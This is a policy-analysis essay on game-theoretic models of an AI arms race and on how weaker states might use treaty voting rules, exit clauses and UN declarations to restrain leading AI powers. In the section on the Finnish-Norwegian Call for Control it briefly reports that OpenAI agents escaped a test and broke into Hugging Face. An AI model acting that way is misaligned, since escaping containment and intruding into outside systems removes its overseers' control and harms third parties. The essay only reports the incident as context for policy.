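A government that puts the danger at 10% and the prize at 2 would refuse the treaty in every row except the first. But the follower gains 0.73 from the treaty and the leader loses only 0.08, so if the two could trade at roughly these values, the follower could compensate the leader and keep most of its gain. It might offer market access, or terms that let the leader keep part of its advantage.

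Getting the leading state to sign a treaty is easier than getting it to comply. Suppose the state values winning the race at 1.5, believes that P(doom) is 0.2, and has an 80% chance of winning if it races openly. The expected value of racing is then 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is less than the value of complying with the treaty, so it joins. If a secret head start would then raise its chance of winning to 88%, the expected value of cheating is 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.88 = 1.06. This is more than the value of complying, so the state has a reason to break the treaty.

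Most weaker states, unlike the follower, have no frontier developer and so no chance of winning. They get 0 from a race and would accept almost any treaty. If they refuse to sign, the leader still expects 1.08 from racing. Because they cannot threaten to race, they have to change the leader's payoffs, odds or beliefs. In this example, the leader would join if a penalty for staying out cut the value of winning by 8%, or if denying it chips lowered its odds from 80% to 74%. These small changes are enough because the leader in the example is nearly indifferent between racing and joining. If the prize were 3, it would expect 2.16 from racing, and neither measure would change its decision.

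Beliefs about the danger of AI can change fast. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in May 2026 American officials were discussing an emergency channel on AI with Beijing, after Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, alarmed both capitals. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that the Trump administration had shown little interest in such talks until a few weeks earlier. The change came about because an American company's model frightened its own government, not because of anything a weaker state did.

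The change was limited. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, but Trump refused to slow down. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Stanford HAI found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March, which suggests a smaller lead, but the American calculation uses the president's own estimate. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's opposition to worldwide rules.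 A leading state that expects 1.08 from racing would behave much like this, since none of these promises requires it to give up any of its lead.

### Whether danger restrains a race

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model is simplistic. It has two players, each of which either keeps the agreement or abandons it, and the race ends in total victory or total loss. They think the main weakness may be that the model treats defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, because a government would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Giving defeat some value makes racing more attractive. If defeat is worth 0.3, the leader whose odds fell to 70% expects 0.9 × (1.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.03 from racing and again refuses the treaty. They also concede that a state far ahead could give up some of its lead to be more careful, which would make racing safer and the treaty less useful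 to it.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes the more basic objection that a shared danger does not deter anyone once a race is under way. Suppose a state is sure its rival will race regardless. The state has a 50% chance of winning if it races too and a 20% chance if it holds back. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, it compares 1.5 × (1 − P(doom)) × 0.5 with 1.5 × (1 − P(doom)) × 0.2. The danger appears on both sides and cancels out, so the state races however large the danger is. Tan's own model is more elaborate and concerns when to deploy, but the cancellation works in a similar way. He concludes that even a serious accident would not stop the race while the winner takes everything. He proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the loser a share of the prize.

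The cancellation holds only if one side's restraint doesn't change the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose restraint can reduce it. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm decides at every moment how fast to advance. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above a safety threshold, which rises steadily as research and institutions improve. A leader that pauses therefore makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for a time, because a firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its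 rival responds.

The two papers disagree about whether others would still follow a leader that stopped. In Tan's paper, states take their rival's acceleration as given, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms watch each other and adjust. An agency that showed each leading state what the other was building would make Fudenberg and Koh's account more accurate. Weaker states could help run such an agency, but it would be most useful at intermediate levels of danger, where the leaders would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same.

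### What the treaty would freeze

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the treaty preserves the present balance of power, so the leader gives up a victory it thinks likely. A pause can instead leave the leader likely to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a moratorium on superintelligence between a frontrunner and a laggard. If both pause, the frontrunner is still more likely to build superintelligence first, but later and safely. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe means a loss of C, which can be many times larger than the prize. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

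The paper does not report a case where the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning, but its formulas can be applied to one. With a winner-takes-all prize and the paper's lower level of technological uncertainty, the laggard is the obstacle to a treaty. The frontrunner will pause if the laggard also pauses at almost any cost of catastrophe (C), from 0.04 upwards. The laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.1, because racing is its best hope of overtaking. The frontrunner will not pause alone while C is below about 2.9, so both race below that level. Two equal states could settle into a joint pause once C passed 1.6, but a race would also be self-sustaining until C reached 8.9, so each would need strong assurance that the other would pause.

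Chinese officials seem to see American proposals this way. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to "pace the frontier" while tighter export controls preserved the democracies' lead. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in the Brussels Times, argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while America was ahead. China is closing the gap in models and adding electricity supply faster than America, so it would be accepting a limit just as its own advantages began to matter.

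China is likely to reject a treaty that locks in the American lead, and the United States is likely to reject one that removes it. When weaker states call for a pause without saying what would happen to that lead, they leave out the issue the two leading states care about most.

### Promises that lose their force

A leader might try to escape this dilemma by keeping its lead and promising not to abuse it. Tan's proposal to share the prize also needs such a promise, because the winner has to hand over the loser's share after winning.

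A state's incentive to keep its treaty promise weakens as its lead grows. In Aarne and Petrie's model, two equal states each expect 0.675 from a race, so both prefer an equal treaty worth 1. If one of them later has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, which is more than the treaty. At 95%, racing is worth 1.28, and once the state has won safely, it holds a prize worth 1.5. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AI reaches human level are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to accelerate research sharply. It lists the "veil of ignorance", the period when nobody knows who will come out ahead, among the opportunities that close early. Acting early helps to get states to sign, but it does not ensure that the eventual winner will honour the agreement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found the same difficulty with rising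 states.

Aarne and Petrie expect leading and following states to want different promises. A leader would rather guarantee other states' sovereignty, for instance by agreeing not to build technology that undermines their nuclear deterrents, and otherwise continue developing AI. But nobody can list every such technology in advance, and by the time a new one appears, the follower may be too far behind to insist on anything. The follower therefore has reason to use its remaining military and economic leverage early to ask for limits on the size of the lead.

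In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They worry that a rival might attack first if it expected American AI to threaten its survival. In their model, state A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A sends a costly signal, and state B then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If B waits, A can exploit its advantage. An aggressive A gains V_D by doing so, and B loses V_B, which is greater than c.

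The signal can work only if A would lose something by breaking its promise, and that loss must be at least as large as V_D. Money that A has to spend whether or not it keeps the promise, now or in the future, does not show that A is restrained. An aggressive state would spend it too, since it has even more reason than a restrained state to avoid an early attack. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive state. If breaking the promise would lose it 3 in reputation, it will promise restraint and later break the promise for a net gain of 7. If it would lose 12, it will keep the promise, so B can rely on the promise without knowing which type of state A is.

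Two problems make so large a penalty hard to arrange. A sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and foreign disapproval matters less to a state that no longer needs foreign partners. Intentions can also change when a new government takes office or when power tempts the current one. If a restrained state might turn aggressive with probability p, B should wait only if p is at most c/V_B, the cost of war divided by B's loss from domination. If those are 2 and 20, p can be at most 10%. Few foreign governments would be 90% confident that the United States will still be restrained several elections from now.

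Patell and Guest suggest measures that would make it harder for the United States to break its promises, or leave it worse off if it did. Congress could take more control over first strikes, and developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. A more speculative idea is escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to move against the host and its main target at the same time. American companies already run data centres abroad, but these would work as escrow only if the United States could not quickly replace the lost capacity at home.

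The model implies that the leading state has little reason to earn the trust of most weaker states, though the paper does not discuss this. A gives something up to send a signal because B might attack, and Brazil or Kenya cannot credibly threaten to do so. They will have to wait and see what the leader does, whether or not they believe it. They might still benefit from a signal meant for China if it protected every country's sovereignty. They should give little weight to a promise made only to them unless somebody could still impose the penalty for breaking it after the United States had won. Chips on foreign soil might keep that penalty enforceable for a time, but a vote in an AI agency probably would not.

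The prospect is less bleak if no state gains a decisive lead. Patell and Guest stress that a decisive lead may be technically impossible, and that even if a state gained one, it might be temporary. If the lead is temporary, a promise has to last only until other states catch up, and a leader that expects to need foreign suppliers and customers again has ordinary reasons to keep it.

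## Voting rules, vetoes and the right to leave

Most weaker states cannot punish a leading state for breaking a promise, but inside an institution they may be able to stop it from changing the terms of the agreement. Whether they can depends on how members vote and what a member loses by leaving. Some institutions give Kenya the same formal voting power as the United States, while others have founding treaties that give the United States more.

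### Who can pass a decision and who can block it

A state may be able to block decisions without being able to pass any. The table compares four common rules on both counts.

| Rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All members together | Any member | NATO |
| One state, one vote | Any majority of members | Half of the members | UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions |
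| Weighted voting | Members with enough votes, however few they are | Members with enough votes, sometimes one alone | International Monetary Fund |
| Special vetoes | A set number of members, with no veto holder against | Any veto holder, or enough of the others | UN Security Council |

Early international organisations required unanimity because governments thought that imposing a decision on a state against its will would violate its sovereignty. Technical unions began to vote by majority in the nineteenth century, because their work was narrow and requiring unanimity made it impractical. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, traces this change in a rough survey, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Of the organisations founded in the decades after 1944, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity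 and 20% weighted votes.

Powerful states rarely let equal votes decide anything they care about. In the UN General Assembly, a majority of small states often outvotes the large ones, but the large states foresaw this and made sure the Assembly's resolutions would not be binding. In the Security Council, the five permanent members insisted on a veto, and smaller countries insisted on a high voting threshold in return. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, so even when all five permanent members agree, they need four others, and any seven of the ten elected members can together block it.

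Weighted voting usually gives more votes to members with more money. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mainly on the size of a member's economy, and only about 5% are divided equally. Amendments need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with more than 15%, enough to block an amendment by itself. In 1997 the IMF's governors approved a reform to give reserve assets to members that had joined too late to receive any, about a fifth of the membership. It took effect only in 2009, after the United States accepted it. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026), which uses data on more than 60 organisations, finds that richer countries accumulate more power even when votes are sold to everybody at one price, because each vote costs them less relative to their income.

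Intelsat, which ran the global satellite communications system from 1964, shows how finely negotiators can divide the powers to pass and block decisions. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nobody could pass anything against it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. If 60 days passed without agreement on a budget, contract or launch, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. Under a second set of agreements, in force from 1973, the United States accepted a cap of 40% of the votes. It could have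 built a system alone, but it wanted the political credit for a shared one and needed foreign countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

### Exit clauses as insurance

A state that expects to lose votes may still join if it can leave. At the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which founded the IMF, the Western powers wanted votes weighted in their favour. Weaker countries feared that the large members would later use those votes to change the Fund's policies at their expense. The Loop recounts that the Western powers granted the weaker countries an exit clause because the Fund could do little for global financial stability without them. A member can leave by written notice, effective the day the Fund receives it. An adviser to the US State Department thought that knowing members could leave "acts as a brake" on how the large members use their votes. Poland left in 1950,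 Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, argue that exit clauses and vetoes serve the same purpose, so weak states will join only if they have one or the other. An earlier working paper of the same title sets out the argument as a game between two blocs, the core and the weak. The core can win any vote that does not require unanimity, and the weak cannot. Both benefit from the organisation as first agreed. The core then proposes a new policy that makes it better off by x and the weak worse off by x, and the weak accept it, veto it if they can, or leave.

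Suppose, using invented numbers, that the core states gain 10 from the original bargain and the weak states gain 4, compared with 0 for each group if the organisation did not exist. If the weak states leave without a legal right to do so, they lose the 4 and a further 3 through legal disputes, disruption and damaged reputation.

| Rule | x that the core obtains | Core's payoff | Weak bloc's payoff |
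|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Majority vote, no right to leave | 7 | 17 | −3 |
| Majority vote, free exit | 4 | 14 | 0 |

Under unanimity, weak states veto any change that hurts them, so the original bargain stands. Under majority voting without a right to leave, the core can set x at 7. The weak states' payoff is then 4 − 7 = −3, the same as if they broke away, so they accept this. If they can leave freely, they will do so once their payoff falls below 0, so the core raises x only to 4.

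The weak states can foresee this before they sign, and they refuse the second arrangement because they do better by staying out, which gives them 0. The core therefore offers a safeguard to avoid losing an organisation worth at least 10 to it. It prefers a right to leave, which gives it 14, to a veto, which gives it 10. If the weak states could make the offer instead, they would demand a veto and get it, because the core would still do better than with no organisation.

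With these numbers, an exit clause gives weak states little protection. It keeps them from ending up worse off than outsiders, but the core takes everything else. Daßler and colleagues expect real majorities to take less, because they observe some norms of fairness and do not know exactly how much the others will tolerate. The model also assumes that a state with a legal right to leave loses nothing by leaving. A government that may soon need an emergency loan would lose a lot by leaving the IMF, even with a legal right to do so. If leaving makes the weak states worse off by 3 in practice, the core can again take 7, as it could without the clause. A country that depends on American AI models would be in much the same position in an American-led AI organisation.

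### The evidence from 264 organisations

The theory predicts that exit clauses will be more common where states cannot veto decisions. The working paper tests this on 264 organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, while the published article's sample ends in 2005. For each organisation, Daßler and colleagues recorded the original voting rule and whether the founding treaty let members withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks an exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal.

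| Voting rule at founding | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority with equal votes | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The theory predicts this order, because weighted voting usually leaves weak states the most exposed. But other differences between organisations might explain the pattern, so Daßler and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an exit clause change with the voting rule when other factors are held constant. Before those factors are included, the odds are about 2.4 times as high where decisions do not need unanimity. The full model adds inequality of power among the founders, differences in how they vote at the UN, the number of members, enforcement powers, the subject the organisation deals with, and whether it dates from after the Vienna Convention. The odds are then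 about four times as high, although missing data reduce the sample to 171. The probability of an exit clause is 40% under unanimity and almost 70% under the other rules.

Exit clauses are also more likely where the founders were unequal in power. The predicted chance of one is above 90% where the founders were most unequal and did not need unanimity, and below 20% where they were equals with a veto each. Under the theory, states with unusual preferences should also want the insurance of an exit clause, but organisations whose founders voted less alike at the UN were no more likely to have one. Daßler and colleagues suggest that UN votes are too rough a measure of what states want from a particular organisation.

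The figures in the table do not show that the voting rule causes the exit clause, because founders choose both together. But they help test a rival explanation, that states write exit clauses simply because the future is uncertain. If each state feared a shock that hurt it alone, it would want a way out under any voting rule, and the shares in the table would be similar across voting rules. The figures cannot show whether the clauses restrain anyone afterwards. In the model, the core holds back to prevent an exit, so a clause that works perfectly is never used. A useless clause in an organisation that treats its members well would also go unused.

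### When the outvoted state is the strong one

"Weak" in this model describes a state's position in the voting, so a rich and heavily armed country is weak if most members disagree with it. An exit clause can then protect a powerful state that is outvoted, as the European Union's Article 50 did. *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* (Huysmans 2018) traces Article 50 to the concerns of prospective members that would have no veto over later changes. The eastern European states about to join got the clause they wanted, but it was the United Kingdom, one of the largest members, that used it. A strong state can also obtain an exit right that no other member has. The constitution of the World Health Organization contains no exit clause, but the United States reserved a right to leave on a year's notice when it joined in 1948.

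The model also includes a term for the temptation to leave while the others keep their promises, which in AI applies mainly to the leading states. Suppose the United States gains 4 from a treaty limiting frontier models, but would gain 6 from the head start if it left and China stayed within the limits. With a free exit clause, it leaves even if the majority asks nothing more of it. If leaving also brought losses of 3, it would gain only 3 by leaving and would stay, and the majority could tighten the limits until its benefit from the treaty fell from 4 to 3. China would probably drop its own limits soon after an American exit, which would make the head start worth less than 6. But Kenya would gain no head start by leaving. The same exit clause therefore gives the United States a threat that Kenya does not have, and the other members must leave the United States at least as well off inside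 the treaty as it would be outside.

A rich state that is outvoted can stay in an institution and put pressure on it by withholding money. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which cut the American contribution to the UN unless members received votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The following year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives the general reason for allowing large states more votes, which is that they may otherwise take part less or work behind the scenes to undo decisions.

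Giving every state a veto removes a strong state's reason to leave, but it also lets that state block any tighter limit. In *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck (2024) studied twelve cases of powers dissatisfied with an institution, including the first Trump administration's treatment of the World Bank, the World Trade Organization, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal. They found that the fewer ways a power had to block or avoid outcomes it disliked, the more radically it acted against the institution. The cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that weaker states that deny a leading state any veto should expect it to do more than cast a protest vote.

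United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) describes withdrawal as often a state's last attempt to obtain changes it could not get from the inside. The state leaving is frequently one whose power is declining and whose preferences have moved away from those of other members. Daßler and colleagues argue in The Loop that declining Western powers now use vetoes and exit clauses, which the founders meant to reassure weak states, to extort concessions or sabotage organisations.

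### Equal votes in the world trade system

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 gave each member one vote. According to Beder's *Uruguay Round Negotiations*, members replaced majority votes with consensus from 1959, after many developing countries had joined, so that no bloc of those countries could take control. Consensus means that no member present formally objects, so in theory each country had a veto.

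*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) calls this arrangement organised hypocrisy. Countries followed the rules when they launched a round of trade talks, so a bargain at that stage had to suit everybody. They used power to close the round, and the closing produced binding law. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda throughout. They still had a reason to keep consensus, because they learned what other countries would accept when every country spoke up.

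The United States and the European Community drew their power in GATT from the size of their markets. Members lowered tariffs in exchange for lower tariffs elsewhere, so those with the most customers had the most to offer or withhold. Steinberg (2009), in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*, puts the American share of GATT members' combined output at about 65% in the early years. By 1973 it had fallen below 40% and the Community's share had passed 20%, so the two needed each other. They often reached agreement with Canada and Japan first, then presented the result to the other members.

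In 1991 the United States and the European Community used the right to leave to defeat other countries' veto. Developing countries had long refused several agreements that the two wanted on matters beyond tariffs, and under consensus nobody could make them accept. The two therefore planned to withdraw from the GATT of 1947 and sign a legally separate treaty with the same substance, which their negotiators called "the power play". Only countries that accepted the whole package, including the agreements they had refused, would receive the new treaty's guarantees of market access. A country that refused would keep its veto in the old treaty, but that treaty would no longer give it access to the world's two largest markets. The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work on these terms in 1995, a clear example of what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

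Developing countries did better afterwards. They began to take joint positions on bundles of issues, so the United States or the European Community could no longer split them by offering one country a concession on the issue it cared about. They blocked several American and European proposals in the Doha Round. The power play also became hard to repeat, because by 2009 the United States and the European Community had signed trade agreements with dozens of countries that guaranteed access to American and European markets even if the WTO's guarantees disappeared. But blocking proposals did not get developing countries the cuts in farm protection they wanted, and the two powers moved much of their negotiating to bilateral deals.

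Consensus also gives some members a stronger veto than others. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that members differ in their ability to sustain a veto, and that consensus favours the status quo. A government that holds out alone may risk losing a loan or a trade preference. *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations* (Schneider 2011) finds that the division of money in routine European Union bargaining also depends more on political and economic leverage than on formal rules. Weak states do better on exceptional occasions, such as the admission of new members, when the others need their consent.

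### Rules for a body that sets capability thresholds

An international AI body might set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra duties for a model's developer. One threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without help. Members would have to decide where to set the thresholds, how to test whether a model exceeds one, and what its developer must do if it does.

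Under unanimity, the original text matters most because any member can block a change. A strict threshold would become more demanding for the leading states as AI improves, and they could not loosen it without every other member's consent. Unanimity would also protect developers if the tests went out of date, since a single government could block new ones.

The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when members cannot agree. A veto protects the developer if a model is allowed until the body declares it dangerous, but protects whoever is most worried about the model if those above a threshold must wait for approval. The WTO offers a precedent for reversing the default. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, whereas a WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The reform lasted until December 2019, when the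 appeals body could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges, which still required consensus. An AI body with automatic rulings would need a way to fill its technical posts that no single member could block.

If each state had one vote, weaker states could set any threshold they liked. The leading states would probably accept such a rule only if decisions were advisory, as in the UN General Assembly, or if members that voted against a decision were exempt from it. Under the original GATT, members that opposed a major amendment were exempt in this way. In either case, a leading state could remain a member without being bound by the votes it lost.

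If votes were proportional to AI compute, the United States would have about 72%, China 10% and all other countries 18%, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The United States could then pass any decision that needed only a simple majority. If decisions needed 85%, the United States and China together would be three points short. The other countries could block a decision if nearly all of them voted together, but they could not pass one on their own.

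Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes voting rules for an organisation that would build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and settle most questions alone. Decisions on a model's basic aims, its deployment or the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founding members, so any four founders could block a release. America's allies could not force a release or pass a stricter safety rule over its objections. The proposal is tentative. It would give the allies more influence over important decisions than Intelsat's first rules did, but countries outside the founding group would have little say.

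A treaty can also slow a state's exit. The treaty of the International Criminal Court requires a year's notice, and a state that leaves cannot escape cases already under way. An AI treaty could likewise keep its limits in force during the notice period and let inspectors continue examining models trained before the exit. GPT-4 took about 100 days to train, so three months' notice would barely delay a country that wanted a head start, while a year would give its rival time to prepare. The country could still use that year to build data centres. The court's treaty also lets a state leave at once after losing a vote on certain amendments. In an AI treaty, that provision would let a leading state leave without notice as soon as the other members tightened a threshold.

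A penalty for leaving would have to be different for strong and weak members. In the earlier examples, an exit penalty of 3 kept the United States in the treaty, but the same penalty let the majority push a weak member down to −3. The Loop suggests special penalties for powerful members, which would address this problem if weaker members could still leave freely. Such a penalty would work only if the other members already held something of value, as in the chip escrow that Patell and Guest suggest. A leading state has little reason to accept an exit penalty while others can outvote it, and The Loop also suggests giving major powers special vetoes. If the United States accepted both the penalty and the veto, it would lose something by leaving, but the other members could hold it only to the thresholds it had agreed to at the start.

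## Declarations, UN bodies and rival AI blocs

No treaty yet sets capability thresholds for frontier models, so weaker states first have to get negotiations on one started. Their numbers help, because 191 of the United Nations' 193 members host no frontier developer. Together they can put a subject before almost any UN body, agree on wording before the leading states have settled theirs, and set up committees that keep reporting even if the United States objects.

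None of this obliges a leading state to do anything, so a declaration has to work indirectly. It may offer two rivals wording that neither had to propose, the kind of focal point that Keohane and Martin describe. Critics inside a leading state can quote it against their own government, and legislators elsewhere can copy it into law. It is harder to tell whether a leading state or developer then did anything it would not have done anyway, but the order of events helps for several of the 2026 declarations.

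### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN's headquarters in New York, two months after OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

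1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

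At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the appeal, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Early reports gave different totals, partly because two Finnish leaders signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries besides the Commission in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (2026). The appeal remains open to others.

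The launch list of signatories includes Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Eight of the EU's 27 members signed in their own names. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. South Korea was not on the launch list either, so the Netherlands was the only main supplier of chips and chipmaking machines that had signed the appeal.

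The requests are weaker than they appear. A company can drop its own mandatory tests at any time. Only a government that can punish developers can impose tests on them, and neither leading state's government signed. The third request commits nobody to more than exploring an idea. If the institution existed and an American developer found that an unreleased model could break into a well-defended network without help, states would meet only after the developer reported this or an inspector discovered it. The signatories did not say what the meeting could decide. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime, and leaves governments to negotiate all three.

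Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA mostly inspects states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises chose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency built the same way would have full access in Norway and Kenya, where nobody trains frontier models, but in California it could inspect only the sites that the United States chose to offer.

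The appeal has probably not changed what any developer does so far. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists three steps by companies that match the first request. Microsoft released a draft code of conduct on 14 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture on independent evaluation on 18 September, and OpenAI published safety proposals on the day of the launch. The companies might have known that the appeal was coming and moved early. But Støre said that warnings from AI companies had prompted the initiative, so the companies seem to have influenced the governments more than the reverse. Days before the launch, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slower development, which the 22 leaders did not request.

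Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, made a different complaint. He told the news agency behind cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. He is right that a prosecution can start sooner than a treaty, but Kenya lacks the jurisdiction to prosecute and the United States may lack the will. The two approaches are compatible, since European governments can make testing compulsory in their own market while they negotiate.

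### The scientific panel and the Secretary-General

The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested groups, scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military uses of AI.

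The panel is the clearest case of weaker states outvoting a leading one. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour. The United States could not block the appointment under the Assembly's rules. The panel published its first thematic brief the day Stubb and Støre launched their appeal. The brief covered AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

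The United States lost the vote but did not have to change anything. The panel cannot order a company to hand over test results or let a scientist examine an unreleased model. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, could only encourage experts from frontier labs and safety institutes to engage with it. Keohane and Martin think institutions are best at informing each side about what the other is doing, and the panel's lack of authority limits its usefulness in that role. A panel that relies on published work will learn about a dangerous model only after its developer has chosen to describe it. The panel's brief may still matter to governments without their own experts, because it gives them a source of information other than the companies and the leading states.

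Guterres has tried to give these efforts a deadline. On 16 September he named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days later he endorsed the idea of a new institution. In Barbados on 23 November he asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

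A Secretary-General can propose a deadline but cannot enforce one. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to press for the framework from January 2027. A framework from the General Assembly would only be advisory, and either leading state could veto one in the Security Council, so Guterres's proposal would bind a leading state only with its consent. Neither leading state has changed its policy in response. The most likely benefit is that a deadline gives governments that want an agreement a reason to draft one.

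### The Paris Call

In November, French President Emmanuel Macron took a different approach and asked companies to sign directly. A treaty needs the consent of a developer's home state, but a company can make a promise to France without asking the US government. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had also signed the September appeal.

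The ten signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for a little under half of the compute used by the five largest American developers at the end of 2025.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments. Developers promised to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository.

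These promises are more specific than anything in the September appeal, but they leave much to the companies. Outside testing will happen "where appropriate", there are no deadlines, and the signatories did not agree on a level of risk at which a developer must stop. The French group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) also found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué.

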